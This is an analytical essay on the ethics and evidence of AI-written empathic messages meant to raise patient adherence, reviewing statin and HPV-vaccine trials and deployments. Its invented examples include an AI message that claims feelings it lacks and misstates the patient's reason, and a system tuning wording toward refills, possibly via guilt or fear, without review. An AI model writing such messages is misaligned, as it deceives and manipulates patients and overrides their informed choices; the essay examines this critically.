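# The Ethics of Using AI-Generated Empathy to Increase Patient Compliance

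## What AI-generated empathy for adherence is

AI-generated empathy for adherence is the use of artificial intelligence to write or speak messages that sound warm and understanding, in order to keep patients on a treatment. Health services, insurers and drug companies send these messages to ask patients to refill a prescription, accept a vaccine, prepare for a test or change a habit. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from text and generate replies in ordinary language, have made this cheap. A clinic that could once afford only a standard reminder can now send each patient a message that mentions their own worries.

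Senders have two main reasons for using AI-generated empathy. The first is that many patients do not take their medicines as prescribed. *Clinical and economic consequences of medication nonadherence* cites an estimate by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that links this to 200,000 deaths and €125 billion of avoidable spending a year in Europe. The second is that doctors and nurses are short of time. They find it hard to stay warm under a full workload, and their written replies are short. The replies that Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues (2026) took from a hospital's patient portal in *From Generation to Collaboration* averaged 66 words. The AI messages differ from ordinary kindness at a clinic because the sender wants a particular result from them and can often measure whether it happened.

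### Compliance, adherence and concordance

Three words describe the result the sender wants, and they differ over who decides. *Compliance* is the oldest. Horne, Weinman and colleagues (2005), in *Concordance, adherence and compliance in medicine taking*, a report for Britain's National Health Service, define it as the extent to which the patient's behaviour "matches the prescriber's recommendations". The prescriber decides, and the patient either follows or fails to. *Adherence* adds the condition that the patient has agreed to the recommendations. The World Health Organization (WHO) included that condition in its 2003 definition. Horne and colleagues explain that the new word was meant to leave patients free to refuse and to stop doctors from treating refusal as misconduct.

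*Concordance*, a mostly British term, first described the consultation and had little to do with taking tablets. Teaching material from the University of Aberdeen describes a consultation based on concordance as "a negotiation between equals". The term later came to include supporting patients in taking medicines, but it was never widely used beyond the specialists who coined it.

Adherence is now the standard word, but the data behind it often measure compliance. A pharmacy record can show that nobody collected the March refill, but not whether the patient ever agreed to take the drug, or agreed in January and changed their mind by March. Horne and colleagues also warn that adherence can be bad, because a prescription may be wrong or may no longer fit the patient's needs. They assume that adherence is beneficial when the patient had the chance to influence the decision and the prescriber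 chose an appropriate medicine. An increase in refills after a message does not show that either condition was met.

### How common non-adherence is, and why it happens

The usual estimate is that 30–50% of patients do not take their medicines as recommended. Chapman and Chan (2025), in *Medication nonadherence*, report that about a fifth of patients never start a new treatment. Of those who start, some 30–50% do not take it as prescribed, and in some conditions 80–100% stop over long follow-up. Chapman and Chan suspect that the usual estimate is too low once all these stages are counted. However, *Improving medication adherence in type 2 diabetes* cites a meta-analysis of 328 studies that put adherence at 79%, which would leave only about a fifth of patients non-adherent. The studies use different cut-offs and follow-up periods, so a single percentage means little without a stage and a period.

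The numbers are a little firmer for statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs used as the running example below. *The Statin Paradox* (Dylik, Musiał and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 29 studies and found that 27–47% of patients without established heart disease stop taking statins within the first year. Among patients with established heart disease, 19–32% stop. Those who stop die at higher rates, with hazard ratios (relative rates of death over time) from 1.30 to 4.65.

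That last comparison needs care, because people who take their tablets faithfully differ in other ways from people who do not. Chapman and Chan report that, compared with non-adherent patients, those who adhered to a real drug had 0.55 times the odds of dying, and those who adhered to a *placebo* had 0.56 times the odds. Statins do prevent heart attacks and deaths, but some of the harm that observational studies attribute to stopping them is probably due to other differences between people who stop and people who continue. The European death toll is uncertain for the same reason. This matters ethically because the case for pressing a reluctant patient depends on how much the patient stands to lose.

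The causes of non-adherence fall into two groups in Horne and colleagues' account. Unintentional non-adherence comes from limits of memory, dexterity, money or access. Intentional non-adherence comes from what the patient believes and wants. A Croatian heart-attack registry gives a rare count of reasons. Jurišić, Jurin and colleagues (2026), in *One-Year Gaps in Comprehensive Secondary Prevention After Acute Myocardial Infarction*, found that 35% of patients had stopped their statin or took it irregularly within a year, and the registry held a reason for 713 of them:

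| Recorded main reason | Share of the 713 |
|---|---|
| Thought their lipid levels were already adequate | 26.5% |
| Said they were taking the drug, though the registry classed them as irregular | 23.4% |
| Forgetting or uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Side effects | 10.2% |
| Saw no need for it | 9.1% |

The remaining patients gave other reasons, including cost and changes by a doctor. Side effects appear to be a minor reason in the registry, though a quarter of these patients reported some side effect even where it was not the main reason. Doctors gave side effects more weight. In a study of primary care physicians that Dylik and colleagues review, side effects, mostly muscle and joint pain, received 47% of the weighted votes for why patients stop.

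Reminders can help patients who forget their medicine, but neither a reminder nor a kind tone makes it cost less. Chapman and Chan describe a study at a hospital in Lagos in which more than half of the skin patients who had not collected a medicine blamed price or lack of supply. An understanding conversation might help with doubt, for instance when a patient thinks one good blood test means the treatment is finished.

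Patients who refuse treatment after careful thought are a harder case. Chapman and Chan report that the decision to stop a medicine is often a careful one, and that some patients want to regain control over their lives. Horne and colleagues write that, from the patient's perspective, non-adherence is often a logical response to the illness and the treatment. Older adults in the statin studies wanted fewer tablets, and patients with terminal illness expected a better quality of life without them. About a third of patients who stop a statin do not tell their provider, so the sender sees only a gap in their refill records and cannot tell these reasons apart.

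### Kinds of empathy, and what a text can display

Psychologists separate several things that people commonly call empathy. Muthukumar (2025), in *Empathy AI in healthcare*, distinguishes cognitive empathy, which is understanding what another person feels, from affective empathy, which is feeling it with them. A compassionate person also wants to relieve the suffering and acts on that desire. Clinical empathy, the kind medical schools teach, mostly combines understanding with help. Luo and colleagues describe it as understanding a patient's pain, communicating that understanding and intending to help.

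Patients can judge cognitive empathy fairly directly from text. A patient who reads "your legs have ached since you started the tablets, and you want that to stop" can tell whether it is accurate. What happens inside the system that wrote the sentence matters little for this purpose.

Readers cannot confirm affective empathy from a text alone, because words such as "it hurts me to hear that" report a feeling in the writer. *Tool or Companion?* describes AI empathy as a product of learned language patterns rather than embodied emotion, but notes that people still debate how to interpret it. Compassionate concern falls somewhere in between. A program may have no wish to help, but the clinic that runs it can book an appointment, change a dose or phone back, so a message that offers one of these expresses a concern that somebody will act on.

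*Simulated empathy* is language or voice that expresses understanding and concern, produced by a system without any claim that it feels them. *Perceived empathy* is how empathic a patient or rater judges a message to be. Scores for AI empathy measure perceived empathy, which depends on more than a message's wording. In nine studies reported in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025), people rated AI-written replies lower when they were labelled as AI-written, mainly where the replies stressed shared feeling and care.

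### How a system produces an empathic message

The process starts with patient data. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, built a system that collects medication lists, refills, readings from home devices and a short dialogue with the patient. Without such data, an empathetic message can't address the patient's own situation. Luo and colleagues found that 149 of the 163 patient questions in their sample needed information from the patient's own record.

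The simplest way to give a model an empathic tone is to ask for one in the prompt. Training the model further takes more work. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, tried both on replies to patient messages. They fine-tuned models on 144,000 past exchanges between patients and clinicians, and also used preference training, in which a model is given pairs of replies and learns to produce the kind that the trainer marks as better. Empathy was one of eight themes they identified in clinicians' replies. Their example is "You've been doing a great job with your tapering" (tapering is the gradual reduction of a drug). This praises the patient for following the plan, so even in ordinary clinical writing, one sentence can both express empathy and encourage adherence.

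The model then generates the text, and Luo and colleagues found that more strongly empathic rewrites were less faithful to the doctor's original. They asked a Google model to rewrite urologists' replies at three strengths and counted how many medical facts in each rewrite the original supported. The share was 91% for "Empathic" rewrites, 80% for "High Empathic" and 78% for "Extreme Empathic". The model rarely dropped what the doctor had written, but it added material. Two urologists separately read 163 rewrites by a different model and flagged 32 of them. Thirteen contained follow-up recommendations that the doctor had not made, and four had a misjudged tone, such as false reassurance or needless alarm.

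Unsupported additions are not always false, and stricter instructions made the rewrites much more faithful to the doctor's original. On a small set of general questions, rewrites made with the strictest prompt kept 99% of the doctor's facts, and 93% of the facts in the rewrites had support in the original. The stricter versions also scored lower for empathy, as rated by a language model that agreed only moderately with three patients who rated a sample.

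A clinician may or may not read what the model writes. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the model fills a fixed template (what happened, why it matters, what to do next) and a doctor must approve each message before it goes out. Three doctors tried it on 24 cases. They changed about 8% of the content and found no safety-critical errors, but they saved no time because they felt they had to check everything. The pilot is tiny, but the result is believable. If review cancels out the time saved, an organisation that wants to save time has a reason to drop the review. A voice agent talks to the patient directly, so there is no draft to approve.

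In the last step, the sender measures replies, kept appointments or refills. Refills are the easiest to count, but as Chapman and Chan point out, a refill proves only that a pharmacy dispensed the drug. The sender can also use the results to adjust the tone of the messages. Preference training needs someone to decide which of two replies is better. Seegmiller and colleagues based that standard on themes in clinicians' own replies, but a sender could use the same technique with refills as the standard, and the model would then learn whatever wording is associated with collected prescriptions.

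### The forms in use

Clinicians are most directly involved in AI-generated empathy when a model drafts replies to portal messages. A patient writes through the clinic's website, the model drafts an answer, and a clinician edits and sends it. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, includes this feature in its software, using its own prompts and selected data from the patient's chart. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated drafts for 51 patient messages from early 2026 without knowing the drafts' source. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5 for overall quality, against 4.27 and 4.39 for two systems set up in-house, and the widest gaps were in completeness and empathy. So a draft's empathy depends a good deal on who configures the model and what data it can access. Most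 of the drafts answered patients' questions and were not part of campaigns to change behaviour.

Some clinical staff use general chatbots for the same job, outside any dedicated system. In The Hastings Center's *Artificial Empathy*, Daliya Rizvi, a hospital volunteer, describes opening ChatGPT to word a difficult message to a patient and being unsettled by how natural the substitution felt.

Reminders are older than large language models (LLMs), and many are plain texts with a date and a link. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (2026) looks back on a pre-LLM home voice assistant that reminded older adults with mild cognitive impairment to take their medicines, later asked whether they had, and encouraged them if they hadn't. Seven pairs of patients and carers used it for 20 weeks.

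*Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) reports that "Ana", an AI voice assistant at WellSpan Health in Pennsylvania and Maryland, held nearly two million patient conversations between September 2024 and September 2025. Patients made some of the calls, and Ana made others in campaigns to close "care gaps", meaning overdue tests and treatments. The outbound calls are the most relevant here because the health system starts them and wants a particular result. In a pilot that coached patients before a colonoscopy, Ana contacted 1,627 people who had opted in, and 31% completed full conversations.

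Pennic (2026), in *MUSC Health Expands Epic-Integrated AI Agent “Emily” to Retail and Specialty Pharmacy*, reports that a South Carolina health system has also extended its voice agent to retail and specialty pharmacies. In November 2026, Amazon enabled its agents for clinics to handle entire inbound calls, including refill requests. According to Kayser (2026), in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*, the company says that the agents give no clinical advice and transfer callers to staff if the matter is urgent or the caller is frustrated or asks for a person. A patient upset about side effects would presumably reach a person, at least if the system detects that the patient is upset.

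Coaching and vaccine chatbots hold longer written exchanges. A coaching bot may message someone every few days about diet, smoking or tablets, and a vaccine bot answers a person's worries about a particular injection. These chatbots persuade over many turns and can adjust to each answer.

Claims about adherence go well beyond this evidence. In *Beyond Chatbots*, an opinion piece in the trade press, Acharya (2026) says AI agents raise adherence by "up to 30%". Amazon reports early results of about a minute saved per call and fewer callers hanging up. None of the deployment figures above, which cover call volume, handling time and rated quality, measures whether patients took their medication.

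### Four example messages

In this invented case, a 58-year-old with high cholesterol, who has never had a heart attack, took a statin for four months and stopped because of muscle pain. The patient mentioned the pain during a visit about something else, and a nurse recorded it. Pharmacy records show no refill for two months. The clinic could send any of four messages under its own name.

- **Message A** is a plain reminder. "Your statin prescription is due for a refill. Reply YES to order it."
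- **Message B** is warm and accurate. "You told our nurse that your muscles have ached since you started the statin, and we see you haven't refilled it. That sounds wearing, and it makes sense to want it to stop. Some people do get muscle pain on statins, though the statin isn't always the cause. The tablets lower your chance of a heart attack or stroke. Would you like to talk with your doctor about a lower dose, a different medicine, or stopping?"
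- **Message C** is warm and incomplete. "I've been worried about you. I noticed you haven't picked up your statin, and I know how hard it is to keep up with tablets every day. Your heart matters to us. Shall I order your refill now?"
- **Message D** has no fixed text. It begins as C. The system sends slightly different versions to thousands of patients, records who refills within two weeks, and shifts towards the wording that worked best. No clinician chooses the wording or reads it before it goes out.

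B and C both sound kind, and a rater who did not know the case might score them about equally. B's empathy is mainly cognitive, in that it states what the patient feels and why, which the patient can confirm. B also offers something the clinic can do. C opens by claiming a feeling that has lasted some time, although the "I" in the message does not exist. It then gets the patient's reason wrong, treating the problem as one of keeping up with a daily routine even though the aching muscles were in the record.

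D differs from C in how its wording is produced, which depends entirely on the refill count. The wording might drift somewhere harmless, or towards guilt or fear, and the clinic would know which only by checking the messages. Suppose the patient receives B, discusses it with the doctor, and they agree to stop the statin. B has then failed by D's measure, but the patient is adherent by the WHO's definition because the agreed plan no longer includes the drug.

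## Whether empathic AI changes what patients do

Senders who use warm AI-written messages to improve adherence assume that patients will find the messages empathic, and that patients who feel understood are more likely to follow treatment. There is fairly good evidence that readers find AI replies empathic, at least when they are onlookers who don't know who wrote the text. There is much less evidence that this empathy changes behaviour, and several trials that seem relevant tested reminders, information or easier access to care instead.

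The case for pressing a reluctant patient rests on the patient's health. If the warm wording does nothing for it, that case covers only the reminder and the information, and the warmth needs some other justification. (Kindness may be worth having for its own sake, but then refills are the wrong way to measure it.)

### How empathic readers find AI replies

*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) covers 15 studies from 2023 and 2024 that compared chatbot replies with replies from doctors, nurses and other health staff. In 13 of the 15, raters judged at least one chatbot significantly more empathic than the humans. The two exceptions both concerned dermatology.

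The reviewers pooled the thirteen studies with usable data and found a standardised mean difference (SMD) of 0.87 in the chatbots' favour. An SMD is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores. Researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At an SMD of 0.87, a randomly chosen chatbot reply would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen human reply about 73% of the time. Howcroft and colleagues put the gap at roughly two points on a ten-point scale.

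The 95% confidence interval, the range of averages that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 0.54 to 1.20. Individual studies varied far more. In a study of patient complaints in Singapore, the chatbot was ahead by 2.08, while in one of the dermatology studies, the doctors were ahead by 0.99.

The raters in these studies were clinicians, students, lay people, or patients who stood in for the person who had written, so none of them rated a reply to their own question. They all judged text, even in the one study where patients heard the AI speak, for which the raters read a transcript. Fourteen of the 15 studies used custom measures, most often a single question such as "how empathetic is this reply?". The other used a validated ten-item questionnaire and found a gap of only 0.15, though it covered four patient emails. Howcroft and colleagues rated nine studies at moderate risk of bias and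 six at serious risk.

The human replies were often a weak comparison too. Several studies took their questions from Reddit or other public forums, where unpaid strangers answer. In the earliest of the 15, health professionals rated 45% of ChatGPT's replies as empathic, compared with under 5% of the physicians' replies. Only two studies used clinicians who were writing to their own patients with the medical record available, which is closest to what a clinic would replace. The chatbot was ahead by 0.48 for internal medicine messages, but the doctors were ahead by 0.99 in the dermatology study.

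Length explains some of the gap in empathy ratings. In a study of questions about breast reconstruction, ChatGPT's full-length answers did better than those of the surgical staff, but its brief answers did not differ significantly from theirs. Busy clinicians write short replies, while ChatGPT can easily write 300 words. The extra length may still be a real advantage to patients, since a longer reply can deal with more of what they asked.

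The pooled studies all used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which are much older than the models clinics can buy now, so AI's advantage in written replies may well have grown. But the raters did not know who wrote each reply, and labelling a message as AI-written tends to lower its score.

Onlookers also cannot easily judge whether the empathy is accurate. Only the patient would notice from message C that the clinic had forgotten about the muscle pain.

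### The other things a message does

Suppose the clinic sent message A, the plain reminder, to half its patients and message B to the rest, and more of the second group went back on treatment. The clinic would not know whether empathy caused the difference, because B also takes longer to read and adds a fact about muscle pain, a reason for taking the drug, an offer of a different dose and a way to reach the doctor.

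Trials of chatbots have the same problem on a larger scale. A chatbot gives information, sends reminders, holds a person's attention for several minutes and sometimes helps book the appointment, all in a friendly tone. The more of these other features the comparison group also receives, the better a trial can separate out the effect of empathy. Howcroft and colleagues say that empathic care by humans improves satisfaction and reduces pain and distress, but that the clinical relevance of the gap between chatbots and staff is uncertain.

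### Chatbots against leaflets

Large language models can change what people say they believe. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, cite studies on politics, misinformation and health in which models shifted attitudes, often more than human persuaders did. They note that many of these studies compared the model with little or no intervention and measured attitudes immediately afterwards. They tried to improve on both points in their own trial, run from the University of Pennsylvania.

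The researchers recruited 1,297 parents online in the United States, Britain and Canada in March and April 2025. Each parent had a child of eligible age for the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus that causes almost all cervical cancers, and said either that the child had not received it or that they did not know. On average, the parents rated their chance of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 on a scale from 0 to 100. About a week later, the researchers randomly assigned them to four groups.

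One group got no message. Another read their own government's HPV material, about 600 words long, for at least three minutes. The other two groups chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o for at least three minutes. The researchers instructed the model to "very effectively persuade parents to ensure their child receives the HPV vaccine" and to acknowledge concerns, and they gave it each parent's own top reason for holding back. The "default" chatbot wrote in the model's usual style, with paragraphs and bullet points. The "conversational" chatbot used a chatty tone and wrote no more than three sentences at a time.

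The table gives the gain in intention over the group that got no message, in points on the 100-point scale, with the standardised effect size (d) in brackets.

| | Straight after | Day 15 | Day 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health materials | 13.5 (0.53) | 6.1 (0.18) | 5.9 (0.17) |
| Default chatbot | 12.1 (0.48) | 3.3 (0.10), not significant | 3.7 (0.11), not significant |
| Conversational chatbot | 8.4 (0.33) | 3.8 (0.11) | 3.0 (0.09), not significant |

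The chatbots and the government materials all worked at first, but most of the effect had gone within two weeks. By day 45, only the government materials still had a statistically significant effect. In Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026), the senior author, Sharath Chandra Guntuku, says the effect of the written page "actually lasted longer". This slightly overstates the results. The default chatbot narrowly missed significance at day 45 (p = 0.053), and the researchers found no significant difference when they compared the chatbots directly with the materials at that point. It is safer to say that the chatbots did no better than a government web page and may have done slightly worse.

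No group had significantly more children vaccinated, but this result is uncertain because few parents in any group acted within 45 days. The odds of vaccination in the default chatbot group were 1.72 times those in the no-message group, with a confidence interval from 0.89 to 3.31, which is consistent with anything from a slight fall in the odds to a tripling. The team had planned for 431 parents in each group but got about 324.

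Dropout also makes the chatbots' early results harder to interpret. Of the parents who opened the second survey, 39 in the default group and 33 in the conversational group left before giving their intention, compared with 11 who got no message and 9 who got the materials. Parents with missing answers had started out slightly more hesitant about vaccines. The researchers estimated the missing answers statistically and got similar results with other methods, but no correction would fully account for any parents who left because they disliked a machine arguing with them.

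Parents rated the default chatbot 0.33 points more empathetic than the materials on a five-point scale, but it did not persuade them any more than the materials did. They rated the conversational chatbot no more empathetic than the web page and less so than the default chatbot. The default chatbot's longer answers came across as more caring, even though the conversational chatbot's chatty tone was meant to make it feel more like a person. Longer answers also came across as more caring in the studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed.

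Sehgal and colleagues also had a smaller model score each sentence for empathy from 0 (none) to 3 (high). The chatbots averaged about 0.6 and the government materials 0.04. A text with almost no empathy therefore persuaded parents at least as well as one with a fair amount, so empathy evidently isn't necessary for this kind of persuasion. It could still have helped, because the materials scored nearly twice as high as the chatbots for evidence and more than twice as high for their focus on preventing cancer. The default chatbot's warmth might have made it more persuasive, but its weaker factual content might have reduced its persuasiveness by as much.

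A larger American trial had much the same result. *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent* reports on 7,368 people, recruited in October 2025, who had unvaccinated children or no children yet. Some talked with GPT-4 Turbo about the vaccine, some read a brochure from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and some talked with the same model about an unrelated topic. The vaccine dialogue raised intentions to vaccinate by 9.7 points for sons and 7.7 for daughters. The brochure raised them by 8.0 and 5.5, and neither difference from the dialogue was significant.

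The control group in that trial also spent time with a friendly chatbot, so attention from a machine can't explain the gain. The content about the vaccine probably does. A later analysis of the data did find that the dialogue was more likely than the brochure to produce jumps of more than 30 points. Perhaps a conversation suits a minority of people who have one specific worry that a brochure doesn't address. Sehgal and colleagues cite an earlier version of this work in which the chatbot beat the brochure, though they note that parents had spent much longer with the chatbot.

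### Why empathy went with lower intention

The Pennsylvania team also examined 449 of the conversations and found that parents ended up less willing to vaccinate when the chatbot had used more personal, empathy-focused language. In one analysis that included 23 persuasion strategies at once, "empathy and understanding" had the most negative coefficient.

This doesn't show that empathy puts parents off. The researchers randomly assigned parents to a chatbot, but the amount of empathy depended on what each parent typed. Two parents might both start with an intention score of 30 out of 100. One asks where to book, while the other describes a niece who fainted after her injection and says the family is still frightened. Because the chatbot has instructions to acknowledge concerns, it writes more sympathetic sentences to the second parent, who was already harder to convince. Her doubts explain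 both the extra empathy and her lower final score. The researchers adjusted for starting intention, but this doesn't solve the problem, because two people with the same score can differ greatly in how firmly they hold their views.

There are other reasons to set the correlation aside. "Personal stories" had the largest positive coefficient in the same analysis, although the chatbots almost never told any. "Evidence-based information" had a negative coefficient there but a positive one in the team's other main analysis. Affirmation, which means praising or validating the parent ("You clearly care a lot about doing the right thing") and which many people would also call empathic, was associated with *higher* intention, by about ten points for each step on the rating scale. That correlation needs the same caution, since a parent whose intention is already rising gives the chatbot more to praise.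 Sehgal and colleagues write that the content of the conversations "cannot be disentangled from underlying motivation".

### Access and reminders in a Chinese trial

The best result for a vaccine chatbot comes from China. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, randomised 180 school classes in Shanghai and Anhui Province and analysed data from 2,671 parents of girls aged about 12 to 15. Parents in half the classes got two weeks of access to a chatbot that ran on GPT-4 and drew its answers from a database checked by public health experts. The other half got usual care, which was whatever local promotion was already under way.

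In the chatbot group, 7.1% of parents had vaccinated their daughter or booked an appointment by the end, against 1.8% with usual care, a difference of about one family in 19. The adjusted rate was 3.85 times as high in the chatbot group, with a confidence interval from 2.48 to 5.97. Most of these were bookings, with 75 parents booked and 17 vaccinated in the chatbot group, against 24 and 1 in the usual-care group. The researchers checked vaccinations against official records but relied on parents' reports for bookings. Families paid for the vaccine themselves, and the version most of them wanted was scarce, with waits of half a year or more, so few vaccinations were likely within two weeks.

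The chatbot did not make parents more willing to vaccinate. Willingness fell slightly in both groups, from 74% to 71% with the chatbot and from 72% to 68% without it, and confidence in vaccines did not differ significantly either. Parents' knowledge improved by 0.7 points out of ten compared with usual care, and 49% of the chatbot group consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 18% of the usual-care group. Since about seven in ten parents were willing from the start, the most likely explanation is that the chatbot got some of them to act.

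Several parts of the intervention could have prompted them. The chatbot's database included clinic locations and how to make an appointment, and coordinators resent the link to parents every four days. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that these reminders alone may have kept the vaccine in parents' minds. The usual-care group had neither the reminders nor the database, so the trial can't separate their effects from those of the conversation, let alone its tone.

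One finding that favors warmth may instead reflect which parents chose the warm persona. Parents could use an "expert," which gave detailed answers with references, or a "nurse," which was warm and empathetic. Among those who used the nurse at all, 9.6% vaccinated or booked, against 5.2% of those who used only the expert. Hou and colleagues conclude that the nurse was more effective, but parents picked the persona themselves, and the nurse group included everyone who had tried both. People curious enough to try both were probably more engaged already. Parents who came back to the chatbot more than twice also vaccinated or booked at about double the rate of the rest, whichever persona they used.

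Guntuku objects that comparing a chatbot with nothing, as trials of this type do, "isn't really a fair test". This is right if the aim is to learn whether AI beats a good leaflet. But a health service may want to know whether a chatbot improves on what parents get now. If parents in a rural county get almost no information, usual care is the realistic alternative, and the chatbot seems to have helped them. In the rural classes, 25 of 382 parents in the chatbot group vaccinated or booked, against 3 of 428 in the usual-care group.

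Two other Chinese trials that Sehgal and colleagues mention had similar results. One chatbot increased uptake of a pneumonia vaccine among older adults, and the other increased HIV self-testing. Both were rule-based or hybrid systems, not pure language models, and researchers had built them into a working health service. Talk alone also seems less effective when the action is harder. In an earlier trial by Sehgal's team, a chatbot made people more willing to do a stool test for bowel cancer but did not affect their intention to have a colonoscopy.

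### An experiment that varied the empathic phrases

To isolate the effect of empathic wording, researchers have to change the wording and keep everything else the same. *The Effects of Expressing Empathy/Autonomy Support Using a COVID-19 Vaccination Chatbot* (Trzebiński, Claessens and colleagues, 2023) came close to this with an experiment in Belgium in the early summer of 2021. The 196 participants were Dutch-speaking adults who had not yet had a COVID-19 vaccine. Each spent about three to five minutes asking questions of VaccinChat, a program that matched whatever they typed to a prewritten answer.

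For about half the participants, many of the answers included an extra phrase. Some phrases expressed understanding ("We understand your concerns about possible side effects of a vaccine") or appreciation ("Good question!"). Others stressed that the choice was the user's. The other participants got the same answers without these phrases. The researchers also varied whether an expert or a group of ordinary people recommended the chatbot, but this made no difference.

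The phrases had no general benefit. Participants rated the chatbot's respect for their autonomy at 2.94 out of 5 with the phrases and 3.05 without them. Their willingness to use or recommend it was 3.15 with the phrases and 3.45 without. Neither difference was significant.

When more than about 4% of the chatbot's answers were "I don't understand", participants who got the empathic phrases felt less autonomy than those who got plain answers. The difference was 0.4 points at a failure rate of 13%, which is about one failure per chat, since participants asked about eight questions each on average. Trzebiński and colleagues suggest that human-sounding phrases raise expectations and the failure then disappoints people. They also estimated an indirect effect on the intention to get vaccinated, but it was small and only marginally significant.

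This is the most direct evidence in any of these trials, but it is limited. The phrases mixed empathy with support for autonomy, so their effects cannot be separated. With about 100 people in each group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was around 0.4 standard deviations or more. The harmful pattern depends on the 44 participants who saw any failure, and it appeared for only one of the four measures of conversation quality that the researchers tried. There was no similar pattern for answers to the wrong question, which were about three times as common as "I don't understand".

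The autonomy questionnaire included items such as "I felt understood during the conversation with the chatbot" and "I felt that the chatbot cares about me as a person", so it partly measured perceived empathy. The stock phrases did not raise scores on it, which shows that such phrases may fail to make people feel understood. The experiment therefore can't show whether feeling understood changes behaviour.

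It is hard to judge how far this applies to current systems. A modern language model rarely replies that it doesn't understand. It is more likely to give a fluent answer that misses the point, as message C does, and the Belgian data don't show that warm phrases backfire in that case. But few people would expect "Good question!" to work as well as a sentence that describes the patient's complaint correctly, which a language model with access to the record can write.

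### Chatbots and medication

The adherence trials are closer to the patient in the example, who has to decide to take a statin every day for years rather than make a single decision, as with vaccination. *Artificial intelligence–based chatbots to enhance medication adherence among patients* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) pooled six randomised trials in people with long-term illnesses and found a medium-sized benefit (SMD 0.69, confidence interval 0.17 to 1.22). All six trials compared a tool with usual care, so the pooled result cannot separate the effect of conversation from that of anything else the tools did. A vendor who quoted it as proof that conversational AI gets patients to take their medicines would be overstating the evidence.

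| Patients | What the tool did | Adherence measure | Tool against usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 stroke patients, US | Daily reminders; checked visually that the patient took the pill; alerted staff to missed doses | Pill count | 97% against 91% |
| 182 adults on statins, US | Weekly to monthly nudges and coaching | Days covered by refills | 74% against 64% |
| 262 chemotherapy patients, India | App with reminders and education | Questionnaire | 72% against 28% with moderate or high adherence |
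| 439 adults with high blood pressure, Pakistan | Daily WhatsApp reminders, coaching, doctors on call day and night | Pill count | 83 of 220 adherent against 2 of 219 |
| 85 people with type 2 diabetes, Spain | Reminders, weekly coaching and answers to questions | Questionnaire | Rose from 59% to 72%, against a fall from 60% to 52% |
| 4,640 heart patients with late refills, US | Messages after a refill was a week late | Days covered by refills | 63.0% against 60.6% |

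All six tools sent reminders, and none of the trials compared a warm version of a tool with a plain one. One tool watched people take their pills, and another gave them access to a doctor at any hour. Either feature would probably improve adherence even if the messages had no warmth. The review's broad definition of "AI chatbots" covers all six tools, but they work in quite different ways.

Chen and colleagues also report an I² of 97%, an estimate that nearly all the variation between trial results reflects real differences in effect rather than the luck of which patients ended up in which group. The figure of 0.69 is therefore an average of several different effects across the six trials, and the interval from 0.17 to 1.22 describes the uncertainty about that average. A range for what the next programme would achieve would be much wider and would include the possibility of no benefit.

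When results are this heterogeneous, the usual method of pooling gives trials fairly similar weights, so a large trial loses most of the advantage of its size. The American trial of late refills had 4,640 of the 5,636 patients, and its result works out at an SMD of less than 0.1. The Indian trial had 262 patients and a result of about 1.2, based on patients' own reports. Patients in these trials generally knew whether they had the tool, and someone who has had months of friendly reminders may feel some pressure to report good behaviour.

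The trial of late refills is also the closest to the statin example. The adjusted gain was 2.3 percentage points, with an interval from 0.4 to 4.2, and it was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. A gain of two points could still matter across millions of patients, but it gives little reason to expect that a message will change what one patient does after stopping because of muscle pain.

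Reis, Pereira and colleagues (2025) were more cautious in an earlier review, *Artificial intelligence-based tools for patient support to enhance medication adherence*. They excluded tools that only sent reminders, found three clinical trials, and judged the studies too different to pool. They rated the risk of bias as moderate to high and called the evidence weak. In the largest trial, the AI picked which patients should get a phone call, so its effect on adherence did not come from how it talked. They report adherence gains of 6.7% to 32.7%, which puts Acharya's trade-press figure of "up to 30%" near the top of the range.

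### What would settle the question

The evidence so far gives no good reason to think that empathic wording raises adherence by much, but it doesn't rule out a useful effect. The HPV trials mostly involved a few minutes of contact with people who had no relationship with the sender. Someone deciding each month whether to stay on a statin might respond differently to a clinic that seems to remember them. A patient who feels understood might also mention a side effect they would otherwise have kept quiet about. That could lead to a better prescription, and none of these trials would have counted it as a success.

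A cleaner test would compare message B with a second version that leaves out the sentence "That sounds wearing, and it makes sense to want it to stop". A neutral sentence could take its place to keep the length equal. Both versions would give the same facts, the same offer of a lower dose and the same route to the doctor. The clinic would send each version to half its patients and follow them for a year, recording what they took, whether they talked to a doctor and whether they still agreed with the plan.

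If 60% of patients returned to treatment after the plain version and 62% after the warm one, the trial would need more than 9,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Even this would test only part of B's empathy. B's first sentence, about the patient's aching muscles, shows understanding, but the patient also learns from it that the clinic knows about the side effect, so cutting it would remove information as well as empathy. Sympathetic phrases can be separated fairly cleanly from a message's content, but an accurate understanding of the patient's problem is often the content itself. The Pennsylvania chatbots offered some of this understanding, since they had information about each parent's main reason for holding back, but they did no better than a web page written for everyone.

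The sender of message D has enough patients to run such a trial. But D changes many features of the wording at once, so the sender could not tell from refill counts whether a message worked because it was kind, came often or made people feel guilty.

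## Motivational interviewing by people and by machines

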